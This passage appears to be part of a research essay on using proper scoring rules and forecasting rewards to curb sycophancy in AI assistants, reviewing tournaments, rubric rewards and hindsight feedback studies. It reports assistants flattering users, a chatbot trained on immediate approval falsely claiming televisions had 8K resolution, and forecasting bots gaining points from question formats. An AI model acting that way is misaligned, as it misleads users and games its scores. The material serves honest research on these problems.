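The Brier score also doesn't measure whether prose is readable. After Turtel and colleagues removed GRPO's division, the forecasts became less extreme, but some replies switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, unexpected foreign text and missing explanations, with a possible bonus for explanation quality. These changes reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An assistant would need much more reward for how it writes, since even a model meant only to produce a number needed some.

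### Grading the reasoning instead

A rubric reward grades how a model reached its forecast against a list of criteria. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* as a way to deal with noisy outcomes. Their model researches a question in stages. At the end of each stage, it writes a summary of its evidence, its current probabilities and what it still needs to find out, then continues from that summary alone.

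A judge model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage without access to the outcome. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 15 criteria, covering the searches, the evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the summary. The reward is the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Serious faults, such as invented facts, make the reward −1 regardless of the other scores. The reward is available immediately, even if the event is months away.

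To justify this approach, Chai and colleagues examined 150 forecasting attempts on 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors were correct about as often as attempts without them, and the paper concludes that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But 30 questions are too few to tell whether that is true or whether the errors had little effect on the forecasts, in which case a reward for avoiding them would be of little use.

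They also prove that grading each stage can give the same average training signal as the final reward, with less noise. The proof assumes that the judge's grades are calibrated to the final reward, which can be checked only against outcomes.

The table gives Brier scores for the same 35-billion-parameter model at different points. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO.

| Version | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
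|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, working in stages | not reported | 0.193 |
| After imitation training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then rubric rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Then rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came from working in stages and imitation training, before the rubric rewards. On ForecastBench, most of it came from the rubric rewards, but PPO did much better than GRPO. The main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it can't show that rubric rewards work better than training on outcomes.

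Rubric rewards also bring a judge's opinion back into training. This judge has explicit criteria and more time than a hurried rater, and it penalises unsupported probabilities, but it still rewards reasoning that looks good to it. If a prompt includes a user's opinion, a judge with agreement bias could give higher marks to reasoning that supports the user. A developer could reduce this risk by hiding the user's opinion from the judge, or by checking regularly whether the judge's grades predict Brier scores on resolved questions.

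### Missing tests of agreement and usefulness

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of agreement bias in any of these forecasting models. The nearest evidence comes from Levy's models, which read a short summary of the news before forecasting. One question was whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The summary wrongly concluded that the answer was already yes, and a trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. Levy found that incorrect summaries consistently misled all the trained models.

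These were small models with little training, and most of their summaries may well have been reliable, so they may have learned from the score to trust summaries. To teach a model when to doubt a user, a developer would have to include users' opinions in the forecasting questions, with a realistic share of wrong ones.

Tests of general usefulness are also scarce. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting training improved calibration on three question sets unrelated to forecasting, covering short factual questions and difficult exams. This is some of the best evidence for premise 5, the claim that honesty learned on scored questions carries over to other work. But all three sets have answer keys, so the results don't show how the training affects tasks without them, such as giving advice or writing a cover letter.

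Other results suggest that the transfer is limited. Training on yes/no questions alone barely improved the Brier measure on open-ended questions, and training on open-ended questions alone didn't help with yes/no ones. *AlphaBet* applied Chandak and colleagues' method to its own larger model, whose Brier score improved on one benchmark but worsened on the other, from 0.731 to 0.765. The model also searched and read less after this training, perhaps because the training had always supplied the articles.

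Chandak and colleagues also tested whether the model's probabilities for related questions were consistent with each other. On one measure, overall inconsistency fell by 15% according to their detailed results, although the main text gives 44%. On the same measure, inconsistency between a claim and its opposite rose by 46%. This matters for agreement bias because a model that gives 60% to both "the bill will pass" and "the bill will fail" can end up agreeing with whichever the user believes.

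## What forecasting tournaments show

Forecasting tournaments used proper scoring rules long before anyone trained a language model with them. Entrants give probabilities for the same future events, and the organisers score these forecasts as the events resolve. Recent tournaments also include AI systems, and most of the leading systems run on the same general models as assistants.

### The Good Judgment Project

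In 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments from the project's first two years. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers until then.

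In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to different conditions. Some got no training and others took one of two 45-minute modules. The more effective module taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed, and some worked in teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. In the second year, the project named its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

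The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. These scores add up the squared errors for every outcome, so answering 50% to a yes/no question scores 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
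| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Working in a team helped more than training did, and training did little for people already in teams except in the middle period. The superforecasters did far better than everyone else, mostly because of better discrimination. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Since all 60 top performers joined elite teams, the experiment can't separate their talent from the benefit of working together.

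Researchers now dispute the effects of training and teams. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have scored well by picking easy questions or waiting for more news. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates these choices from forecasting ability. The benefits of training and teams shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Members of the original project reply in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are themselves skills. The original analysis had also standardised scores within each question, and the benefits had remained after a check for timing.

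The stricter definition of ability is more useful for an assistant. Users choose the questions and want answers immediately, so learning to wait or to pick easy questions doesn't help a model serve them.

### What scoring did for people

Every forecaster in the project received Brier scores, so the experiments can't show how much scoring itself improved anyone's judgement. Money probably didn't cause any improvement, because everyone who answered enough questions received the same payment ($150 in the first year and $250 in the second), and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard.

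The scores helped the project find good forecasters. The top performers from the first year stayed well ahead in the second, whereas forecasters who had merely been lucky would have fallen back towards the average. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) also reports consistent differences in skill, based on more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people. *Forecasting Tournaments*, an overview of the competition, attributes the project's win to training, incentives for careful thinking in teams and markets, the selection of talented forecasters, and the algorithms that combined the forecasts. Scoring made some of this possible, but these results don't show that it makes an individual more honest or accurate.

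Regular feedback may have helped too. Mellers and colleagues point out that weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who are well calibrated, also get clear, repeated feedback. But forecasters in the tournament were still quite overconfident despite the feedback. When they gave an outcome a 100% chance, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

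Forecasting tournaments provide only indirect evidence on social pressure. In one study, people who saw the distribution of other forecasts did better than people who didn't. This suggests that scored forecasters can make good use of other people's opinions without simply copying their mistakes, but the crowd's opinion was probably worth following in most cases. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, a study of forecasting teams and groupthink, found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly about probabilities. Neither study compared scored and unscored people under the same pressure to agree with a wrong answer.

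When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the US Federal Reserve would stop tightening. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) reports that superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and were right. This is an anecdote chosen by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. The result could also be explained by skilled people being harder to sway, whether or not anyone scores them.

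### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. It calls the AI systems bots and the professionals Pros. For each question, it compares the probabilities that a team of bots and a team of Pros gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 75%. The bots score −22 if it happens and +47 if it doesn't. If 75% is the correct probability, they lose about 5 points on average. The score is the difference between the bots' log score and the Pros' log score. The bots can't change the Pros' log score, so they still maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

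The table gives the average scores. The third column converts each score into the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome as a percentage of the Pros' probability, using a geometric average. For numeric questions, it uses probability density, which measures how concentrated a forecast's probability is around the outcome.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability relative to Pros' | Pros significantly ahead? |
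|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89.3% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91.5% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 83.8% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 81.8% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions after Metaculus annulled 30 others. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the other 198, so that lucky forecasts on the shared questions couldn't get a bot selected. It then combined the forecasts within each team of ten, using the median for yes/no questions.

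The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. With only 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either group could be modestly better.

Individual Pros had a clearer advantage. In the spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In the summer only four did, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The change in the team score between those two seasons could easily be due to chance. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score against the Pros, from −0.26 for the best ten summer bots to −12.08 for all 274.

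### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. Cassi AI submitted the best of these, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached this level. Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

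The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute had to compare people and models on different questions and adjust statistically for difficulty. It acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely without the teamwork that had helped people in its own project. That is a fair objection to a claim that AI has matched the best human teams. It matters less for an assistant, which would still be useful if it were only as good as a skilled person working alone.

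Copying is a more serious problem. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price with each market question, and an earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum author, calculated how much seeing the price raises scores on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

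Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. So an entry can score well on market questions mainly by staying close to the market price, and most entries lost accuracy by departing from it.

The market price is the closest equivalent in these tournaments to someone else's opinion. It is reliable, so moving towards it improves the score. A model that defers to any opinion in its prompt would therefore look sensible in a tournament, but could still agree with a user who was badly wrong.

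### Accurate forecasts from ordinary models

Most leading bots are general models inside a harness, a program that organises their research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical harness as one that takes a model such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long series of prompts and searches. Alexander asked one such system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. To answer this one-sentence question, the system split the work among several copies of the model and cited 212 sources. It gave a probability of 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know whether these forecasts were right until 2040.

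A simple harness also works fairly well. Metaculus enters its own bots, which search for news, use a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and combine the answers. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the best one ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and placed 18th of 173. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a separate Metaculus tournament that spring, open to people, a similar bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

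These models have been through preference training, so it evidently doesn't destroy the ability to forecast, though it may do some damage. Any damage is hard to measure because outsiders can't enter the same commercial model without its preference training, and because a harness may repair some of the harm, for example by averaging several forecasts. Some companies also train their own models, including on the outcomes of past events, so the best results aren't due entirely to general models. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and sometimes careless with probability, even though de Neufville has a commercial interest in their success through work with the forecasting company Preseen.

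The results suggest an easier alternative to the strong form of the proposal. Assistants may already have good probabilities, and developers may only need to ask for them in the right way. Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster in a job interview, then asks it to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve either way before giving a number. If a user claims that a rival will cut its prices, an assistant could turn the claim into a neutral question, have a separate copy of the model answer it without seeing the conversation, and report the result.

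Tournament questions don't contain a user's opinion, so they resemble only the neutral prompt in the *BASIL* experiments. A model could therefore win a tournament and still tell users what they want to hear. The absence of user opinions limits what the results prove about ordinary conversation, but it also supports hiding the user's opinion when the assistant needs an honest probability.

Hiding everything the user believes would also hide some useful evidence, since the shopkeeper may know the rival personally. The rewriting step would have to remove the user's conclusions but keep their observations, which is often difficult. The assistant also still has to write the reply, and Botas and colleagues found that models defer more when a user assigns a task that takes a claim for granted. An honest estimate of 20% from the separate copy won't help if the assistant then writes a business plan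 that assumes the price cut.

A tournament could directly test how a user's opinion affects a model's forecasts. ForecastBench already runs models with and without a market price. It could also run them with and without a user who says "I'm sure this will happen", making the user right on some questions and wrong on others. The change in log score would show how much accuracy the model loses when it sees the opinion. If a harness prevented most of that loss, training on scores would have less to fix.

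### When winning pays better than honesty

Many tournaments give prizes or prestige to the top few forecasters, so honesty may not be the best strategy, even under a proper score. Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and nine of them report 70%. If the tenth reports 100%, their expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.30, but they have a 70% chance of winning outright. An honest forecast would have produced a ten-way tie.

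Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a less extreme case, in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed with 30 others on five numeric questions. With honest forecasts, this forecaster finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, not much better than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the best distortions came from a search over many noisy simulations. The incentive to distort a forecast became much smaller after about ten questions, so it probably had little effect on a tournament with 297.

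Timing can also spoil a proper score. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open. Consider an event with a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for a year. If it happens, the early forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the early forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52. The forecaster who believes 10% gets the best average score by reporting p, where

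p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74.

The remedy is to divide by the question's full planned length even when it resolves early, so each day has the same weight either way. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen it had noticed the flaw during the IARPA tournament, but the other participants had voted against correcting it. Sempere and Lawsen think the flaw had only a small effect on the project's findings. A developer who scores a model's forecasts of one event on several dates, as *AlphaBet* does, should check for the same mistake.

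In FutureEval, some bots gained points from the format of the questions. One question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, and at first it accepted forecasts on a continuous scale. Because the answer had to be a whole number, some bots put all their probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers. Doubling the density at the correct number adds 69 points to a head-to-head score, even if the forecaster knows nothing more about Airbus. This was much harder for people, who had to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen. The spikes weren't dishonest, since a fractional number of deliveries was impossible, but they earned points for a skill the tournament wasn't meant to measure. Metaculus now converts questions like this one to a format that gives each whole number its own probability.

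To discourage gambling for the top places, Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. In the example with ten people, suppose each person's chance of the prize is one-tenth of (1 − Brier score), so sometimes nobody wins. Honestly reporting 70% then gives a 7.9% chance of winning, while exaggerating to 100% gives 7.0%. The possibility of no winner matters because, if the organisers always award the prize, each person's chance also depends on how many tickets the others hold, and the best report in this example falls from 70% to about 59%. The organisers also have to decide how steeply to reward good scores, because a lottery that is too flat gives people little reason to work hard and one that is too steep encourages gambling again.

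Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem by using the score itself as the reward. But a developer can recreate it by sampling many forecasts and training the model to imitate only the one with the best score. For an event with a 70% chance, the best-scoring forecast will be the highest one sampled if the event happens and the lowest if it doesn't. A model trained on these forecasts will learn to give extreme answers, even though the developer used a proper scoring rule to select the forecasts.

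## Scoring advice and prose instead of probabilities

Tournament entrants only have to submit numbers, but assistants mostly write, explain and advise, so a developer who wants to train an assistant on scores has to find something in its replies to score. Whether developers can turn enough of an assistant's work into resolvable questions (Premise 4) depends on what people use assistants for.

### What people ask for

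The best public figures are in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which uses a language model to sort a million ChatGPT messages a month by topic. The data understate professional use because they leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) found in these data that only 32% of requests in September 2026 were related to work. The table gives Rijo's figures by topic and a rounded figure for information-seeking from *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). The last column is a guess, because OpenAI's categories don't show whether a reply contains anything a resolver could check.

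| Kind of request | Share of requests | Replies whose main claim could be scored (guess) |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health | 28.1% | 30–60% |
| Writing, editing and translation | 21.4% | 5–20% |
| Looking things up | about 20% | 70–90% |
| Images and other media | 8.8% | none |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 4.6% | 70–90% |
| Self-expression and everything else | about 17% | 0–10% |

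If these guesses are right, about 27% to 45% of replies could carry a scored claim. Even at the low end, one month's sample would contain 270,000 such replies, about five times the 52,000 questions that Chandak and colleagues used. Premise 4 holds if "enough" means enough to train on, but not if it means most replies. The scored claim may also be a small part of the reply. For example, someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap needs the steps in the right order more than the probability that the washer has worn out.

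*Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions is now the most common use of ChatGPT at work in the United States, at 21.6% of work requests. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of work use in a year. Decisions usually depend on predictions, so many replies to these requests could include a scored claim, although the outcome might not be known for months.

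### Where assistants agree too much

Agreement bias in personal advice seems most common on subjects where there is little to score. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a model to sort about 639,000 conversations with Claude and found that 6% asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. The model also checked for sycophancy by judging whether Claude pushed back, held its position, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These percentages are approximate because the judge was a Claude model and people checked only a small number of its decisions.

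Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Users challenged Claude more often on this subject than on others, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users challenged it, compared with 9% where they didn't.

Health and personal finance, which together made up 38% of the guidance conversations, involve plenty of checkable claims, but relationship advice involves far fewer. One common fault in relationship advice was that the assistant agreed the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. A resolver would need to hear from the other person too, and might still find no factual question to settle.

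Anthropic reduced sycophancy without using scoring rules. Researchers wrote relationship scenarios in which users pushed back in ways that had previously drawn sycophantic replies. Claude answered each scenario twice, and a separate copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles for the model. The next version, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship guidance and also improved on other subjects. This is encouraging for premise 5, that honesty carries over from the scored questions to the rest. But the two versions differed in many other ways, and training on relationship advice is much closer to the target than training on rice harvests.

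### Scoring what the reader believes

A developer can apply a proper scoring rule to an assistant's ordinary prose by scoring the forecasts people make after reading it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text then make calibrated forecasts. Suppose a doctor reads that condition A is fairly likely but B is possible. The doctor turns those words into probabilities before choosing a treatment, and a scoring rule can grade those probabilities.

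The training used trivia questions with known answers. Another model turned each question into a request for a paragraph about the topic, and the assistant wrote the paragraph. A reader then saw the paragraph and the original question, and gave a probability for each possible answer. The assistant's reward was the log score of the reader's forecast. If the reader puts 60% on the correct answer, the reward is −0.51. If the paragraph confidently names a wrong answer and the reader puts 2% on the correct one, the reward is −3.9.

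Having a person or a large model read every paragraph would have been slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller networks to imitate how a large model reads. One network listed the answers a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each answer a probability. These probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so a paragraph that made ten answers sound certain could have earned a perfect score. To prevent this, the researchers penalised totals above or below 100%.

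Before reinforcement learning, the assistant, Llama 2 7B, had to learn to express doubt. The researchers sampled many paragraphs for each request and had another model merge them into one that stated each claim with confidence matching how often it appeared in the samples. If 90% of the samples gave the band Alt-J as the answer, the merged paragraph would express about 90% confidence in Alt-J. The researchers then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs. This taught it to express a range of confidence levels, which later models trained with RLCR often lacked.

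Readers of the trained model's paragraphs were much better calibrated than readers of a model trained only to be factually correct, and about as accurate or more so. This held for human readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions unlike those in training. The model had never trained on biographies, but when the researchers checked each factual claim in its biographies of 500 people, those were better calibrated too. They were also more accurate, apparently in part because the model made vaguer claims.

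These results support premise 5 more directly than a gain on another quiz would, because a reward based on trivia improved a different kind of writing, biographies. But biographies, unlike advice, are mostly a series of facts. The experiment also included no user opinion for the model to agree with. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, whereas the users most at risk from flattery arrive with a belief. Botas and colleagues later included the user's opinion when they measured how strongly prose supported a claim, but they only tested models and didn't train them.

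### Asking for approval after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep approval ratings but collect them later. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can make that prediction too optimistic. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. A small number of the conversations undermined the user's ability to make decisions, and those users at first rated them positively.

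The main experiment simulated a marketplace. The chatbot could see three products of the same type, each with a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The shopper couldn't see the features but had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After talking to the chatbot, the shopper bought one product or nothing. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data.

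With immediate feedback, the simulated shopper chose the better conversation straight after deciding what to buy. With hindsight feedback, the shopper first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues measured the result separately, using a utility of

- −1 if the product failed the requirement,
- 0 if the shopper bought nothing,
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product was suitable.

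A shopper who pays $1,800 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,000 therefore gets a utility of 0.56.

When Llama 2 7B trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell. By the end, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of the simulated shoppers had bought something unsuitable. A chatbot that persuaded everyone to buy nothing would have scored 0. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18.

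Liang and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B with 200 people, half using a version trained on immediate feedback and half using a version trained on hindsight.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

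People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference. The result also suggests that honesty need not lower approval much, at least when being honest means saying that a television lacks a feature.

RLHS still trains on approval but collects it later. It doesn't apply a proper scoring rule to anything the assistant writes or require the assistant to state how sure it is. A bold recommendation that turns out well by luck can please the shopper as much as a careful one. The human participants who bought nothing learned nothing more in hindsight. If the same is true in training, a chatbot may be penalized only slightly for talking people out of good purchases.

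The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues had the small assistant model simulate the outcomes, utility was still 0.12. They argue that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot can't gain by distorting its advice. But the marketplace has a list of each product's real features, whereas for advice about leaving a job the simulator would have to make up the consequences. If it were given the user's hopeful account first, its mistakes might favour the user.

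The researchers also tested whether marketplace training affected performance on other tasks. The hindsight model did better than the immediate-feedback model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common falsehoods. On another benchmark, TrustLLM, the hindsight model averaged 0.50 for avoiding invented facts, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the immediate-feedback model. TrustLLM also measures sycophancy by how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, with lower scores being better. The original model scored 0.685, the immediate-feedback model 0.700 and the hindsight model 0.667. These changes are in the expected direction but small, and most of the original sycophancy remained after hindsight training.

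### Flattering with true statements

An assistant can flatter without saying anything false. If a user hopes that a supplement works, the assistant can describe only the trials in which it did. Each sentence could be true and stated with well-calibrated confidence, and the user would still be badly misinformed.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose the user has seen some evidence d₀ and tells the chatbot a hypothesis, chosen with a probability equal to the user's belief in it. The chatbot replies with an example d₁ of the kind that would be typical if that hypothesis were true. The user takes it for a random example from the world and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might have chosen and the examples the chatbot might have given,

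average of P(h given d₀ and d₁) = P(h given d₀)

for every hypothesis h. The examples arrive in just the proportions that the user's existing beliefs predict, so on average they teach nothing. But a user who keeps presenting the same hypothesis sees one fitting example after another and grows steadily more confident in it.

In a test of this, 557 people tried a classic puzzle. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, then received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. If someone guessed that the numbers rose by two, a chatbot told to confirm guesses might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

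| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no instructions about which sequences to choose, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm every guess. The confidence results are the clearest. The gap in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance, though the gap between random sequences and default GPT-5.1 could not. The puzzle is abstract, and participants had no stake in the answer. People may be harder to sway about their own marriage or business, or they may be more eager for confirmation.

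The supplement example shows how a score could help with this. Suppose a supplement that works produces a positive trial 70% of the time, and a useless one 30%. Of ten trials, three were positive and seven negative, and the user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplement works. If the assistant describes only the three positive trials and the user takes them as a fair sample, the odds that it works become (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which raises the user's belief to 93%. Describing all ten trials would lower it to 3%.

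Scoring the assistant's individual claims wouldn't catch this, because all its claims about the three trials are correct, but scoring the reader's forecast of whether the supplement works would. If the right probability is 3%, the reader's expected Brier loss is 0.83 after the selective reply and 0.03 after the full account. Band and colleagues' method can therefore meet the objection, provided the developer asks the reader the right question. If the reader is asked only whether a particular trial had a positive result, the selective reply scores very well.

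In the number puzzle, a reader convinced that the numbers rise by two would give 2-8-14 little chance of fitting the rule. Because it does fit, the assistant would receive a very poor score. Asking about 8-10-12 would not reveal the reader's mistake. A developer who takes the scored questions from the user's own messages could therefore repeat the user's bias.

Scoring the reader's belief can also reward selective reporting in the opposite direction. Suppose an advertisement has persuaded the user that the supplement is 90% likely to work. After a full account of the ten trials, the user still thinks it is 23% likely to work. If the assistant hides the three positive trials, the user's estimate drops to about 2%, much closer to the assistant's estimate of 3%. The one-sided reply gets the better score, so training would teach the assistant to manipulate stubborn users towards the truth. That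 is worse than being honest with them, especially if the user's confidence came from something the assistant doesn't know.

One remedy is to ask the reader about the evidence as well as the conclusion. A reader who has to estimate how many of the ten trials were positive will do badly after either one-sided reply. For this, the developer needs a reasonably complete list of the evidence, which is realistic for published trials but not for a quarrel between friends. Band and colleagues trained on one question per paragraph, so their experiment doesn't show how well this would work.

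### What approval still teaches

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* studies ChatGPT conversations shared by a US panel. Health is the largest single subject, at about one conversation in ten, rising to one in eight at around five or six in the morning. Suppose someone writes at that hour about a lump they have just found. One reply gives a 3% chance of cancer and nothing else. Another gives the same figure, along with the usual causes of such lumps and whom to call when the surgery opens. The two replies get the same score if both leave the reader believing the chance is 3%.

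A reader-based score encourages some clarity, because a reader who can't find the answer will forecast badly. But the reader is simulated, so the score doesn't penalize text that would bore or upset a person. Band and colleagues print a sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne in which six of the seven sentences contain a statement of confidence. Those statements help a reader who has to produce probabilities, but most people would find them tiring.

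Approval also carries information about whether a reply was useful. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, users gave 4.45 good ratings for each bad one when they had asked a question, but only 2.76 when they had asked for a task to be done, according to Search Engine Journal. Some of the additional bad ratings may reflect faults that a score for truth would miss, such as a letter that doesn't sound like its sender. Without a reward based on whether people found replies kind, clear or useful, the model would have to learn these qualities from instruction tuning, whose examples give no feedback on the model's own new mistakes.

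A developer could keep approval for these purposes while limiting its influence on beliefs. For each request, the assistant would write several replies, and a simulated reader would make a forecast after reading each one. The developer would discard any reply that led to a forecast more than, say, five percentage points from an estimate made without seeing the user's opinion, then let raters choose among the rest. Raters could still favour the reply that leaned furthest towards the user's opinion, but only within those five points. Calling a user's plan wonderful would count against a reply if it made the reader more confident that the plan would succeed, but sympathy about a bad week would not.

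This filter needs a question to put to the reader. A cover letter usually doesn't provide one, but raters can judge the letter with little risk of giving anyone false beliefs. Relationship advice often doesn't provide one either, and the risk is greater. The developer would then have to rely on raters, who may like being told they are right, or, as Anthropic did, on a judge with written principles.

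## Questions that resolve late or never

Some replies that a developer can't score, such as cover letters, don't need a score. Others answer questions whose answers nobody can look up yet, or ever. For these, premise 4 depends on whether a developer can find a similar question that does resolve, and premise 5 depends on how the model behaves when there isn't one.

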